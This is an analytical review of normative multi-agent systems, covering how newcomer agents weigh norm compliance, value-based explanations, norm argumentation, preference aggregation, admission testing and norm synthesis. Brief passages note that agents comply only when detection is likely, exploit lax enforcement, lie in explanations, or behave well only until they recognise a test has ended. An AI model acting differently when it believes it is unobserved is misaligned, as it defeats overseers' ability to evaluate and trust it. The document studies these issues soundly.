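A self-interested agent can decide whether to comply with a norm without reasoning about values. *Reasoning about Norm Compliance with Rational Agents* (Fagundes, Billhardt and Ossowski) models an agent that breaks a norm when it expects a higher reward from doing so than from complying. The model includes society's reactions in a Markov decision process, so the agent can also consider how a breach would affect its future options. Ossowski, Cerquides and Noriega (2016) represent norms as penalties attached to situations and as limits on which situations an agent can reach, and include the probability that the enforcer detects a breach.

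The simplest version is a single sum. As an illustration, suppose a breach is worth 4 to the agent, the fine is 10, and the agent keeps the benefit even if it is caught. With a detection rate of p, the expected gain is

4 − 10p

At a detection rate of 0.3, the gain from a breach is 1, so the agent breaches. At 0.5 the gain is −1, so the agent complies. The tipping point is 0.4. Ceci and Bianculli use the same reasoning for a bus passenger who faces a €10 fine and a 10% chance of meeting an inspector. On this narrow view, riding without a ticket is rational if the ticket costs more than €1.

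Small changes in the consequences of getting caught can reverse the decision. If the enforcer also takes back the benefit, the expected gain from breaking the norm is 4(1 − p) − 10p, which is −0.2 at a detection rate of 0.3. If the agent keeps the benefit but loses a later deal worth 5 when caught, the expected gain at the same rate is 4 − 0.3 × 15, or −0.5. An agent that considered only the fine would break the norm in both cases, despite the expected loss.

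A newcomer also has to guess the detection rate. Meneguzzi, Logan and Fagundes (2014), in *Norm Monitoring with Asymmetric Information*, study what happens when the guess is wrong. In their Parking World, an agent crosses a grid of 25 cells to reach a goal worth 1. Visiting most cells gives a reward of −0.04. Stopping in a no-parking cell gives 0.5 if the agent is not detected and −1 if it is. Eleven agents each learned under a different detection rate, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, and then moved to a world where the rate was 0.5.

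The agents used to weaker enforcement received more sanctions and did worse than they expected, while those used to stricter enforcement got exactly what they expected. Meneguzzi and colleagues point out that an agent which overestimates enforcement gets no signal that it is wrong, so it may keep complying more than a fully informed agent would. They say these agents could have earned more by exploiting the laxer enforcement. On the stated payoffs, though, an illegal stop at a detection rate of 0.5 loses 0.25 on average, so the cautious agents were right to comply. The argument is stronger at a true rate of 0.2, where each stop would gain 0.2 on average and an agent that still believed the rate was 0.6 would never find out. A host could exploit this by watching newcomers closely at first and relaxing later.

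### What obedience reveals

Suppose two newcomers face the breach worth 4 and the fine of 10. One cares only about its own gain. The other also cares about what the norm protects, and counts the harm from a breach as a loss of 5 whether or not anybody detects it. (These numbers are again invented.) Their expected gains from a breach are:

| Detection rate | Agent that cares only about its own gain | Agent that also counts the harm |
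|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1 | −6 |
| 0.3 | 1 | −4 |
| 0 | 4 | −1 |

At a detection rate of 0.5, both agents comply every time, so a host cannot tell them apart from their records, however long those are. The difference appears only when enforcement weakens, which is also when the host can do least about it. Close supervision at entry makes this worse, because the newcomer builds its good record when obedience reveals least about its values. A host learns more from how the agent behaves when it believes it is being neither checked nor tested.

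A breach isn't proof of bad values either. Ceci and Bianculli contrast the doctor, who took no payment, with a cryptocurrency firm that willingly handled transactions for ransomware hackers. They warn that an automated system that can't distinguish the reasons for breaches will treat them all the same. They also cite a review in which a quarter of the surveyed papers described breaches as positive, for example because they made work safer. That figure doesn't show how often breaking a rule helps, but it is enough to rule out measuring alignment by simply counting violations.

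### When a newcomer should defer

The main reason for a newcomer to defer is its ignorance. If it sees no point in a norm, it may not have met the situation the norm exists for. Its estimate of the residents' values is also uncertain, as the experiments with simulated firefighters and drivers showed, and a mistake about those values can make a harmful breach look helpful. Residents also rely on each other's compliance when they plan. If a whole fleet runs the same software, its vehicles could repeat one bad exception at hundreds of junctions on the same day.

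But an agent that always defers will sometimes defeat the purpose of the norm it is following, as a car would if it hit the fallen cyclist to avoid crossing a solid line. And when norms conflict, it can't defer to all of them. Ceci and Bianculli also fear that automated compliance which ignores the principles behind the law could encourage thoughtless conformity, which they consider especially dangerous as the world becomes less democratic.

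How far a newcomer should defer depends on how sure it is and how much harm a mistake would do. Suppose departing from a local norm does 2 units of good if the newcomer has judged the situation correctly and 10 units of harm if it hasn't. If q is the probability that it is right, departing is worth 2q − 10(1 − q), and complying is worth 0. If it has no time to ask, it should depart only when q is above about 0.83. If it can ask someone who knows the answer, and the delay does 0.5 units of harm, asking is worth 2q − 0.5. It should then comply when q is below 0.25, ask when q is between 0.25 and 0.95, and depart without asking only when q is above 0.95. A recent arrival will rarely be that sure of anything except plain emergencies, so it should mostly comply or ask. Its confidence can grow with experience, but should grow more slowly for uncommon situations.

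These calculations assume that the newcomer and the host agree on what counts as good and harm. The host's own concern for safety can justify a car crossing the line to avoid a cyclist, and residents can judge whether it was right. But if a car breaks a local norm because its builder values something the residents don't, it imposes the builder's values on them, and more confidence doesn't make that acceptable. The hardest case is an unjust host norm, such as a custom of refusing rides to members of some minority. Complying would make the newcomer a participant in the injustice. The builder can have the car openly refuse to follow the norm or keep the car out of the city, and others can challenge either choice more easily than a secret exception in the software.

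## Settling conflicts by explanation, argument and aggregation

A newcomer that decides alone whether to comply can only guess how the residents will react. It could also explain itself, argue its case, or have its values combined with theirs. These methods require residents to listen, answer or say what they care about.

### Explaining a breach

Bella comes to the office without a mask during a pandemic because the office is free of infection risk and masks give her eczema. Her colleague Alice, who cares about health, is wearing one. Bella tells Alice about the lack of risk but doesn't mention her eczema. Alice updates her belief about the risk, works out what she would do in Bella's place, and accepts the explanation if she would also go without a mask.

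Tzeng, Ajmeri and Singh (2024), in *Value-Based Rationales Improve Social Experience*, introduced Exanna, a framework for agents that explain their actions. An Exanna agent learns if-then rules from experience, such as "if there is no risk and I am with a colleague, wear no mask". To explain an action, the agent starts with the rules behind it, then deletes any private fact that has no connection with its own values or the observer's.

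The researchers tested Exanna on 200 simulated agents that move between a hospital, a park, five homes, five offices and five parties. At each step, an agent moves to a location and has a 50% chance of meeting another agent. It decides whether to wear a mask, explains its choice and receives approval or disapproval. In the main runs, half the agents valued only health and half valued only freedom, which here means following one's own preference about masks. In a second set of runs, each agent gave a weight of 0.7 to one value and 0.3 to the other.

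The study compared Exanna with two alternatives. In the Share-All society, agents disclosed everything about their situation, and in the Share-Rules society, they disclosed their decision rules in full. The table shows the averages. "Social experience" is an agent's payoff from its own action plus other agents' reactions, on a scale from −3 to 3. "Privacy" is the share of private facts that an agent withholds, and "flexibility" is how far it departs from its own goals. Both range from 0 to 1.

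| Agents' values | Measure | Share-All | Share-Rules | Exanna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposed | Explanations accepted | 58% | 58% | 60% |
| Opposed | Social experience | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| Opposed | Privacy | 0 | almost 0 | 0.25 |
| Opposed | Flexibility | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| Mixed | Explanations accepted | 60.8% | 59.5% | 63.2% |
| Mixed | Social experience | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.65 |
| Mixed | Privacy | 0 | almost 0 | 0.25 |
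| Mixed | Flexibility | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.25 |

Tzeng and colleagues measure effect size with Glass's Δ, which divides the difference between two averages by the standard deviation of the baseline, and they call 0.8 or above large. With opposed values, Exanna's advantage in social experience is 1.80 over Share-All and 3.11 over Share-Rules. For flexibility, the figures are 1.59 and 2.89, though the comparison with Share-All isn't statistically significant. For privacy, the effect size against Share-All is infinite because agents that always disclose everything show no variation. A large Δ can therefore accompany a small or limited practical gain. Exanna agents, for example, still gave away three quarters of their private facts.

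The effect sizes for accepted explanations need more caution. With opposed values, Tzeng and colleagues report 1.80 and 3.11, the same figures as for social experience, which looks like a copying error. With mixed values, they report 1.00 and 1.69, and the advantage over Share-All could be due to chance (p = 0.1). Agents rejected more than a third of all explanations in every society.

Some of the improvement came from agents changing what they did. When values were opposed, Exanna agents at first met more disapproval than agents in the other societies, but they soon learned to depart from their goals. The freedom-loving agents did most of the adapting. Their flexibility was 0.09, compared with 0.06 in the other two societies, while the health-minded agents' flexibility hardly differed between societies. Bella would probably have given in, since more than 90% of agents in all three societies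 learned to wear a mask in the office with a health-minded colleague, even when there was no risk and they preferred not to. The simulated office rewards mask-wearing regardless of risk, so a good explanation about risk removes only one of the reasons to wear a mask.

A newcomer would also find explanation harder than these agents did. Tzeng and colleagues assume that agents can identify each other's values, but a newcomer has to infer them and may offer a reason that its listener doesn't care about. The observer also takes the actor's word about the risk, so an actor would benefit from lying. Even an honest explanation can mislead, because tailoring it to the listener can calm a dispute without helping residents predict what the newcomer will do. Bella, for example, doesn't mention her eczema, which may be her main reason for not wearing a mask. If the office later became risky, Alice would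 expect her to put one on, but the eczema might stop her.

### Scoring a norm by someone else's values

Agents can consider each other's perspectives before they communicate. In *Perspective-Dependent Value Alignment of Norms* (2024), Montes, Osman and Sierra propose that agents use theory of mind, the ability to attribute mental states to others, to reason about each other's values. As Osman describes it, an agent can then analyse a norm from another agent's perspective as well as its own. The alignment formula of Sierra and colleagues shows how this could work, because it specifies whose preferences produce the score. The newcomer would calculate the score once with its own preferences and again with its estimate of the residents' preferences.

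The car whose builder values quiet enters the city whose drivers sound the horn at every blind bend. The city is considering three norms, which score as follows (all the numbers are invented). The car gives a weight of 0.5 to safety and 0.5 to quiet. The residents give 0.6 to safety and 0.4 to speed.

| Norm | Safety | Quiet | Speed | Newcomer's total | Residents' total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
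| Sound the horn | 0.6 | −0.8 | 0 | −0.10 | 0.36 |
| Slow to walking pace | 0.6 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| Put up mirrors and check them | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.30 |

A newcomer that looked only at its own totals would propose walking pace, which the residents like least. If it uses both columns, it can propose mirrors, the second choice of each side. Osman suggests that such reasoning could eventually help agents negotiate over norms. The two sides would still have to negotiate, because the residents slightly prefer the horn and somebody has to pay for the mirrors.

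The residents' column is only as accurate as the newcomer's estimate of their values, including what the residents mean by each value. Montes, Osman and colleagues (2023), in *Value Engineering for Autonomous Agents*, propose that designers define each value as a goal that a situation can satisfy to some degree, with a threshold for how much satisfaction is enough. For instance, an agent could judge economic equality by the Gini index and act only when satisfaction falls below its threshold. If satisfaction is 0.65, residents with a threshold of 0.6 are content, while a newcomer with a threshold of 0.8 wants a new tax. If the newcomer has learned that the residents value equality but assumes that they share its threshold, it will wrongly expect them to support the tax.

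Montes and colleagues propose that agents choose their society's norms together, by voting, argument or negotiation, while humans keep control of what each value means. They accept that the resulting norms may conflict with some members' values. Their paper includes no experiments, so it can't show how often these methods would succeed.

### Letting the norms argue

With the Jiminy advisor, the machine itself simulates the argument between stakeholders. Each stakeholder supplies a set of norms in advance, called an "avatar", and a program works out which arguments follow from these norms and which of those arguments defeat each other. *Building Jiminy Cricket* (Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre, 2018) illustrates this with a smart home that detects a teenager smoking marijuana where that is illegal. The home can do nothing, alert the parents, or alert both the parents and the police.

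The stakeholders' norms support these arguments:

- The family regards smoking marijuana as bad behaviour that the parents should hear about. Once they know, the home should not call the police.
- The manufacturer wants to do good to its customers, and therefore not to report them unless the law requires it.
- The law treats a minor's smoking as illegal, and illegal behaviour as a reason to alert the police.
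- The child argues that smoking for a medical purpose doesn't count as illegal.

The child's argument would defeat the legal one by breaking the link between smoking and illegality. But the home has observed that the smoking is recreational, which defeats the child's argument. This leaves the legal argument in conflict with those of the family and the manufacturer. The program looks for the largest sets of arguments that have no internal conflict and can counter every attack from outside. It finds two such sets, one that has the home call the police and one that forbids the call.

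To choose between them, the program compares the values that each set promotes. Liao and colleagues assume a ranking that puts legality first, then responsibility, privacy, autonomy, doing good to consumers, and health. Under what they call the democratic principle, one set is at least as good as another if, for every value in the other, it has one ranked at least as high. Legality outranks everything, so the home calls the police. Under the elitist principle, the comparison here depends on each set's lowest value. Both sets promote health, which is ranked last, so they tie.

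Despite its name, the democratic principle lets a single value decide this case. If privacy or autonomy ranked above legality, the home would not call the police. Liao and colleagues take the ranking as given, but a newcomer and its hosts may disagree about the ranking itself. Argument is more useful when the parties disagree about facts or about whether a norm applies. If the home had found that the smoking was medical, the argument for calling the police would have failed under any ranking.

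In a later version, *The Jiminy Advisor*, Liao, Pardo and colleagues (2023) avoid a fixed order of stakeholders or values because people may never agree on one. They also reject majority rule and don't always put the law first. Their program first checks whether the stakeholders' arguments already settle the conflict. If they don't, it combines the stakeholders' norms, which can produce arguments that no stakeholder could have made alone.

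A smart speaker sold in Norway shows how pooling works. The law supplies the norm that firms doing business in Norway must comply with the GDPR, the European data protection regulation. The manufacturer supplies the norm that registration in Norway counts as doing business there. It also wants the speaker to collect data without the user's explicit permission when the speaker detects a grave danger. From the first two norms, the program can derive that the manufacturer must comply with the GDPR, which is an objection to the manufacturer's own plan to collect data. If pooling fails as well, Jiminy applies its own rules about whose view takes precedence in the context at hand, though two options may still be equally justified.

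Moving such a device to another country would mean replacing the law's avatar, which is feasible because the law is written down. But nobody has the authority to supply norms for the drivers who edge out at the junction, so the builder would have to reconstruct their avatar by observing them. The stakeholders also need a common vocabulary. Jiminy can handle only the kinds of situation that the stakeholders foresaw, although its operators can add norms later.

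### Combining the weights

Some disagreements about ranking survive every argument. Lera-Leri and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Pluralistic Value Alignment*, combine several value systems into one by a method called ℓp-regression, which chooses the group's weights so that they lie as close as possible to the members' own. Tzeng and colleagues note that it can follow different ethical principles, such as maximum utility or maximum fairness. For a single value on which member i puts a weight of wᵢ, the method picks the group weight c that minimises

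|w₁ − c|ᵖ + |w₂ − c|ᵖ + … + |wₙ − c|ᵖ

The number p determines how much large disagreements matter. When p is 1, only the total distance counts, so a tightly clustered majority prevails. As p rises, the largest distance counts for more, and in the limit the method minimizes the distance between the result and whoever is furthest from it.

As an illustration, suppose four residents put a weight of 0.2 on quiet and one newcomer puts 0.8 on it.

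| What the method minimises | Group weight | Each resident's distance | Newcomer's distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total distance (p = 1) | 0.20 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Squared distance (p = 2) | 0.32 | 0.12 | 0.48 |
| Cubed distance (p = 3) | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Largest distance (p → ∞) | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Choosing p is therefore a political decision, and its consequences grow with the size of the society. With 400 residents instead of four, minimising squared distance gives about 0.201, so the newcomer has almost no effect. Minimising the largest distance still gives 0.5, so the newcomer moves the group weight halfway to its own position. "Worst off" here also means only furthest from the group weight, but a resident who can't sleep may suffer more from a gap of 0.1 than a car's builder does from a gap of 0.6.

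The method relies on honest reports, and some choices of p reward lying more than others. If the newcomer claims a weight of 1 instead of its true 0.8, minimising the largest distance gives 0.6, which is closer to its true weight than the honest result. A single resident can cancel this gain by claiming 0. With squared distance, the newcomer's lie changes the result less, from 0.32 to 0.36. With total distance, the lie changes nothing, because the result depends on the middle member's weight. Total distance is therefore the hardest for the newcomer to manipulate, but in this example it also gives the newcomer no influence.

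Everyone also has to mean the same thing by "quiet", and a compromise may suit nobody, as with the averaged weights of the Swiss train travellers.

### What is left in two seconds

Suppose the self-driving car meets another driver in a street too narrow for both. At 30 km/h the car covers about 17 metres in two seconds, so the two have no time for a discussion.

| Method | What it presumes | What the car can use in two seconds |
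|---|---|---|
| Explanation | Honest statements, a listener with time to weigh them, shared terms | A signal such as flashed headlights; the reasons have to wait |
| Perspective-taking | A good estimate of the other party's values and what they mean | The whole calculation, if the estimate is already stored |
| Argument | Norms supplied in advance, a shared vocabulary, accurate observations | Conclusions already worked out for familiar situations |
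| Aggregation | Honest weights, shared meanings, agreement on p | The group weights, if the society has already settled them |

Only work done beforehand helps much here, and even that has limits. Alcaraz observes that systems which reason explicitly about duties, such as Jiminy, often struggle in uncertain, large and continuous environments, where an action's consequences are unclear and breaking a rule may be unavoidable. Streets are usually environments of this kind. The stored values may also be wrong for the person in the other car, who might be a tourist or on the way to hospital. When the car can't tell, its builder should probably have it fall back on an action the other driver can understand without a shared theory of values, such as stopping early and leaving a gap.

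Explanation can still help after an encounter. Exanna agents act first and give their reasons later, and a car's operator could likewise explain the car's actions to a resident who complains. Residents could then object, and the builder could change the stored weights before the next encounter. But that process takes weeks and depends on the builder replying.

### How much a newcomer should count

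The calculations above gave the newcomer the same say as each resident. One argument for this comes from Liao and colleagues, who say that the people and institutions affected by a system's moral behaviour should be able to state their moral preferences. This applies regardless of length of residence, since a family that moved to the city last week crosses the same junctions as everyone else. Newcomers may also notice faults that residents have stopped seeing, and they have less reason to respect norms that took no account of them.

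Residents, on the other hand, have organised their lives around the existing norms and will have to live with any change after a short-term visitor has left. The newcomer may also want a change only because it doesn't yet understand the society. When arrivals and departures leave norms and values mismatched, Ajmeri and colleagues want the society to realign them by refining its norms and influencing its members' values. If a society recalculated all its norms at every arrival, they would be hard to rely on.

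One compromise is to let a newcomer's weight grow over time. If it starts at half a resident's, minimising squared distance in the example gives 0.27, rising to 0.32 at full weight. The discount needs an end date, because otherwise a host can dismiss its critics indefinitely by calling them new.

Artificial newcomers create a further problem for equal counting, because a builder can copy them. If five identical cars, each with a weight of 0.8 on quiet, join the four residents, minimising total distance moves the group weight from 0.2 to 0.8, while minimising squared distance moves it to 0.53. A company could outvote a small town by shipping more cars. Minimising the largest distance prevents this, since the group weight is 0.5 however many cars join, but the first car alone moves the weight halfway to the company's preferred value.

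It makes more sense to count people than cars. Somebody chose the car's weights, so giving both the car and its builder a vote would count the builder twice. The passengers and nearby pedestrians have their own interests, and each of them can count once, however many cars the company sends. In the city whose custom is to refuse rides to a minority, a group weight calculated only from the drivers' values would leave out the people being refused. Even if everyone were included, a formula that settled halfway between refusing and serving them would give the wrong answer, so the city shouldn't use a formula to decide that question.

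## Admission, enforcement and norm change by the host

A host can act before a newcomer causes a conflict by refusing it entry, restricting what it does once inside, or changing the norms. How much of this the host can do depends on how much of the society's activity it handles, which is nearly all of it in an online auction and very little on a city street.

### Deciding who may enter

Hosts have the most control in an electronic institution, a computational analogue of a human institution (de Jonge, Rodriguez-Aguilar and colleagues, *Infrastructures to engineer open environments as electronic institutions*). *AMELI* (Esteva, Rosell and colleagues, 2004) presents software that enforces an institution's rules while mediating agents' interactions. In an auction run this way, a bid could reach the auctioneer only if the bidder had registered and bidding was open. AMELI can interpret any institution's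 specification, so a host doesn't need new software for each set of rules. De Jonge and colleagues also describe a version that runs over a peer-to-peer network.

An auction host whose software sits between bidders can be relaxed about an applicant's values, although bidders could still collude over an outside channel that the software would not detect. A city has no such layer between its drivers, so it has more reason to care about which ones it admits.

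Sierra and colleagues end their paper on the alignment formula with an open question that amounts to an admission policy. Given a society's norms N and values V, which subset of a group of agents G is best aligned with the norms? In symbols, the host wants

G* = the subset G′ of G with the highest Algn(N, V, G′)

Which applicants a host should admit depends on how it combines their individual alignment scores. Suppose four applicants score the host's norms at 0.9, 0.6, 0.2 and −0.4. If a group's alignment is the average of its members' scores, the best subset is the first applicant alone, since adding anyone else lowers the average. If it is the sum, the host admits the first three, whose scores are all positive. Neither rule considers how many members the society needs.

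A bigger problem is that the score measures how well the norms suit the agent, which is weak evidence of how the agent will behave. A swindler may give the norms of a trusting market a very high score, while an honest trader who finds them tiresome but would follow them anyway gets a low one. Sierra and colleagues also assume that every agent's preferences are known, but a host rarely knows an applicant's. Even with perfect information, selecting for fit protects bad norms from criticism. In the city where drivers customarily refuse rides to a minority, the drivers who are happy to refuse are the best aligned.

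### Testing newcomers among strangers

A host can instead observe how an applicant behaves with other agents. The best-known test of this kind is Melting Pot, which *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) introduced with about 85 scenarios, using reinforcement learning to reduce the human labour of building them. The paper suggests that success requires an understanding of trust, generosity and forgiveness, as well as stubbornness and deception.

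*Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) describes a procedure for testing how well agents cope with unfamiliar partners. Each scenario combines a physical setting with a background population of agents. The agents under test first train in that setting without meeting the background population. The testers then put the two groups together, usually so that each tested agent meets both familiar partners and strangers, and see how well the tested agents cope without further training. The test is therefore closer to a group of agents entering a society together than to one agent entering alone.

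Melting Pot came out before language-model agents were common. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) reports on a contest that built on it and tested such agents in situations where participants' interests partly coincide and partly conflict. The agents that did best with new settings and partners tended to be persuasive, adaptable and good at following norms. A host should want to separate these skills, because an agent that persuades residents to go along with it could do as well as one that adjusts to them. The contest was conducted entirely in language, and the report leaves non-verbal cues, which a self-driving car would need at a junction, to future work.

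A newcomer that passes every trial may still fail after entry. An agent that fails 3.5% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing 85 pass-or-fail trials in a row. To rule out a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 with the same confidence, the host would need about 30,000 trials without a failure. These figures also hold only if the trials resemble conditions after entry, which is doubtful. Melting Pot deliberately tests agents in physical settings they already know, so that any failure can be attributed to the unfamiliar agents around them, but a self-driving car in a foreign city meets unfamiliar drivers and unfamiliar streets at the same time.

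The strangers an agent meets in a test aren't the host's residents. A city could commission simulated versions of its own drivers, but these would react only in ways their programmers had thought of or recorded. An agent that recognises a test can behave well just until the test ends. If its builder changes the software a month later, the result is out of date unless the host insists on a new test. A trial with one or two cars can't show the effect of a mistake that a whole fleet repeats.

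These gaps are a reason to admit newcomers in stages. *Dynamic assignment of roles, rights and responsibilities in normative multi-agent systems* (Derakhshan, Bench-Capon and McBurney, 2013) studies how designers can allocate norms while an open system is running. A host could similarly start every newcomer in a restricted role and extend its rights later. Pennsylvania does something similar by letting Waymo drive in Philadelphia only with a safety driver.

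### Making breaches impossible or costly

After agents enter, the host can enforce a norm through regimentation, which makes the norm impossible to break, or through sanctions, which punish members caught breaking it. A barrier across a bus lane is an example of regimentation, while fining drivers caught on camera is an example of a sanction.

With regimentation, the host doesn't have to guess what newcomers want or how they estimate the risk of getting caught. But it blocks breaches the host would have approved of, such as crossing a solid line to avoid a fallen cyclist. It also makes a mistake in the norm much harder to escape, as it was for the volunteers whom the imagined uHelp app wrongly stopped from asking for help.

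If nobody can deviate from a norm, the host also loses information about whether the norm fits people's values, because it has only complaints to go on. Ajmeri and colleagues point out that a single deviation may be noise, while a pattern of deviations and complaints indicates a poor fit.

A host that uses sanctions must choose how closely to watch and how hard to punish. As before, suppose that a breach is worth 4 to a newcomer, who keeps the benefit even if caught. Suppose also that the host's checks catch every real breach but wrongly flag 1% of honest acts. To deter breaches, the expected fine must be at least 4, so the share of acts that the host checks must be at least 4 divided by the fine.

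| Fine | Share of acts the host must check | Honest acts wrongly fined |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40% | 1 in 250 |
| 40 | 10% | 1 in 1,000 |
| 100 | 4% | 1 in 2,500 |

With a large fine, the host needs fewer inspectors. Honest members lose an average of 0.04 per act in every row, but with the largest fine this loss falls on a few unlucky members, who lose 100 each.

The host also can't collect a larger fine than the newcomer can pay. If the newcomer owns only 50, a fine of 100 deters no better than a fine of 50, and the host has to check 8% of acts instead of 4%. A program may own nothing, and its owner can delete it and start another under a new name. The host therefore needs a deposit or an owner it can hold responsible. In Ajmeri and colleagues' model, every agent belongs to a human or an organisation that is accountable for it, and more accountable as the agent becomes more autonomous.

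It seems sensible to regiment a norm only where a breach could do irreparable harm and a good reason to breach it is hard to imagine. The host has to accept some breaches of other norms if it is to allow exceptions and find out which norms don't work.

### Searching for better norms

When a host suspects that its norms are at fault, it can use Montes and Sierra's method to search for better ones automatically. The designer describes the society's possible states, writes norms with adjustable numbers, and gives each value a function that scores a state from −1 to 1. A search program then looks for the numbers that produce the highest alignment with those values.

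Their example is a society of 200 agents, each of whom starts with a random amount of wealth between 0 and 100. Ten of them always try to evade tax. At every step, the program sorts the agents by wealth into five groups of 40 and applies four norms:

- The collection norm sets the share of its wealth that each group pays into a common fund.
- The redistribution norm sets the share of the fund that each group gets back, after the fund has grown by 5%.
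- The detection norm sets the chance of catching an evader, up to a maximum of one half because enforcement is difficult.
- The fine norm sets what a caught evader pays on top of the tax.

The first two norms have five numbers each and the others have one each, which makes twelve numbers to choose. The host cares about two values:

equality = 1 − 2 × Gini index

fairness = 2 × (share of evaders in the poorest group) − 1

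The Gini index runs from 0, when everyone has the same wealth, to 1, which is maximum inequality. "Fairness" here means only that evaders should end up poor. At the start, the Gini index is about one third and about a fifth of the evaders happen to be in the poorest fifth, so the society scores 0.34 for equality and −0.59 for fairness.

To score a set of norms, the program runs the society for 10 steps, applies the value functions to the final state and averages the results over 500 runs. Unlike the original alignment formula, this score depends only on the final state. As an alternative, Montes and Sierra mention scoring every state along the path and taking the average or the minimum.

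The search uses a genetic algorithm, which imitates breeding. It starts with 100 random sets of norms. To choose each parent, it draws two sets and keeps the one with the higher score. It then blends the numbers of two parents to make new sets. The five best sets survive unchanged into the next generation. The search ends when a set scores above 0.9, after 50 generations without improvement, or after 500 generations in total. The method doesn't need a formula for how each number affects the score, which would be very hard to derive from a simulation.

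Montes and Sierra searched for the norms that scored highest on each value alone and on the product of the two scores, corrected so that two negative scores don't make a positive. They also searched for the norms with the highest value compatibility, which is the lower of the two scores.

| Norms optimised for | Equality | Fairness | Value compatibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equality | 0.95 | −0.28 | −0.28 |
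| Fairness | 0.60 | 0.93 | 0.60 |
| Both scores multiplied | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| Value compatibility | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |

Converting the results back into the original measures shows that the norms for equality reduce the Gini index to about 0.03 but leave only 36% of evaders in the poorest group. In the run that Montes and Sierra plot, most evaders become the richest members of the society. The norms for fairness put about 96% of evaders in the poorest group and still reduce the Gini index to 0.20, although the fairness function does not reward a lower Gini index. The most compatible norms give a Gini index of 0.13 and put 87% of evaders in the poorest group.

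The scores of 0.95 and 0.93 are not necessarily the best possible, because the search stops as soon as it passes 0.9. The search for compatibility also gained little compared with multiplying the scores. It raised the lower score by 0.03 but reduced fairness by 0.14, and Montes and Sierra concede that one could call this a small improvement.

The norms for fairness show that a search can produce bad norms when its measure is badly chosen. They take 72% and 66% of wealth from the two richest groups, where uncaught evaders end up, and send 42% of the fund to the middle group. The poorest group pays 1% of its wealth and gets 2% of the fund, so evaders who fall into it stay there. But that group has 40 members and the society has only ten evaders, so at least 30 of the people stuck there are honest, and the fairness function doesn't count them. An honest newcomer with very little money would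 presumably join them.

Montes and Sierra want designers to examine the results before using them. To help, they calculate each norm's Shapley value, a measure from game theory that gives the norm's average contribution to alignment. They switch the norm off by setting its parameters to a baseline that leaves the society unchanged, compare alignment with and without the norm for every combination of the other three norms, and take a weighted average of the differences.

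| Norm | Contribution to equality | Contribution to fairness |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | 0.50 | 0.19 |
| Redistribution | 0.03 | 0.45 |
| Detection | 0.07 | 0.46 |
| Fine | 0.01 | 0.42 |

Each column adds up to the total improvement over the starting state, which is 0.61 for equality and 1.52 for fairness. A host that cared only about equality could abolish the fine with almost no loss of alignment. But a norm that scores near zero isn't always useless. Collection scores 0.00 in the system that Montes and Sierra optimised for the product of both values, where adding a norm can raise or lower alignment, so helpful and harmful effects may be cancelling out.

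### When the members change

The 200 agents make no decisions; evaders always try to evade and the others always pay, whatever the rates. Montes and Sierra assume regimented norms in this example and leave out the agents' reasoning to concentrate on the search. Real members who lost 72% of their wealth at every step would hide it, spend it or leave, which is easy in an open society.

Montes and Sierra expect the best norms to depend on who the members are, including how they reason and the proportion of each type. The fairness function shows why. Suppose 50 evaders join the society, so that it has 250 members, 60 of them evaders, and the poorest fifth has room for 50. Even if evaders fill every place, only five sixths of them are in the poorest group, so fairness can't rise above 0.67. The host's score would fall from 0.93 even though it enforced the norms as well as before, and no new tax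 rate could restore it.

In *Value-Guided Synthesis of Parametric Normative Systems*, an earlier version of the work, Montes and Sierra (2021) state that off-line design, which settles the norms before the society starts running, cannot successfully regulate an open system. They describe their own approach as fundamentally off-line. A host could repeat the search for norms whenever its membership changed, but one full search can take up to 25 million simulated runs (100 sets of norms, with 500 runs each, in each of 500 rounds), even for a toy society with twelve parameters. The host would also need a model of how the new members behave, which is what it knows least about.

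*Multi-Value Alignment in Normative Multi-Agent System* uses the same tax society with a wider mix of values. The government wants equality and the middle group wants fairness. The richest want a larger share of total wealth, the next richest want more from the fund, and the poorest want a lower tax rate. The citizens vote to choose among the sets of norms that the program offers, which gives newcomers a say that they don't have in the original search. But the search is based only on recorded values. The second-poorest group has no recorded values, so its members vote on options that the program designed around everyone else's. Newcomers could easily be in the same position.

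### Revising norms while the society runs

Morales, in a dissertation on norm synthesis, writes that open systems are hard to govern because the population changes, outsiders build the agents, and nobody knows in advance how the agents will behave. On-line methods therefore revise the norms at run time. Montes and Sierra describe one design as a "norm engine", a program that runs alongside the society, monitors how well the current norms work and updates them when it detects conflicts.

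*IRON* (2013) presents the Intelligent Robust On-line Norm Synthesis Machine, which is designed to produce norms that are effective, so that they coordinate the agents, and necessary, so that they don't over-regulate the society. In simulated traffic, it produced norms that help cars avoid collisions.

A host could check whether a norm is effective and necessary by watching how agents behave. Suppose newcomers keep colliding with residents at one junction, and the host adds a norm of giving way to the car on the left. The norm is ineffective if drivers obey it and still collide, and probably unnecessary if they ignore it and no collisions occur. Neither check requires access to the agents' software, so the approach suits open societies much better than a search that has to simulate every member.

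Norms that work well individually can fail when combined. *Run-time Norms Synthesis in Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Systems* (2021) gives the example of one norm that requires drivers to stop for a car on the left and another that requires them to stop for a car on the right. Together, these norms prevent collisions but bring traffic to a standstill. The proposed system evaluates norms against several objectives at once, so it can reject such a pair if one of the objectives is to keep traffic moving.

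The size of the rulebook also matters, especially to a newcomer who has to learn it. In *On-line Automated Synthesis of Compact Normative Systems*, Morales, López-Sánchez and colleagues look for compact sets of norms for open societies of self-interested agents. Morales and Wooldridge (2017) address compliance with an evolutionary process that discards unsuccessful norms until those left are rational for the agents to obey. They also tested their method in simulated traffic. If it works outside the simulation, the host can use fewer inspectors, but only for agents whose goals resemble those of the simulated agents. A newcomer that cares more about speed than the simulated agents did may still gain from breaking a norm.

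Engines that respond to collisions also miss problems that don't cause one, such as a close but legal overtaking manoeuvre that intimidates a cyclist. On a real street, the first evidence that a new norm is needed might be an injury. A host would do better with a signal that people's values and its norms are diverging.

### A proposal for value-norm equilibrium

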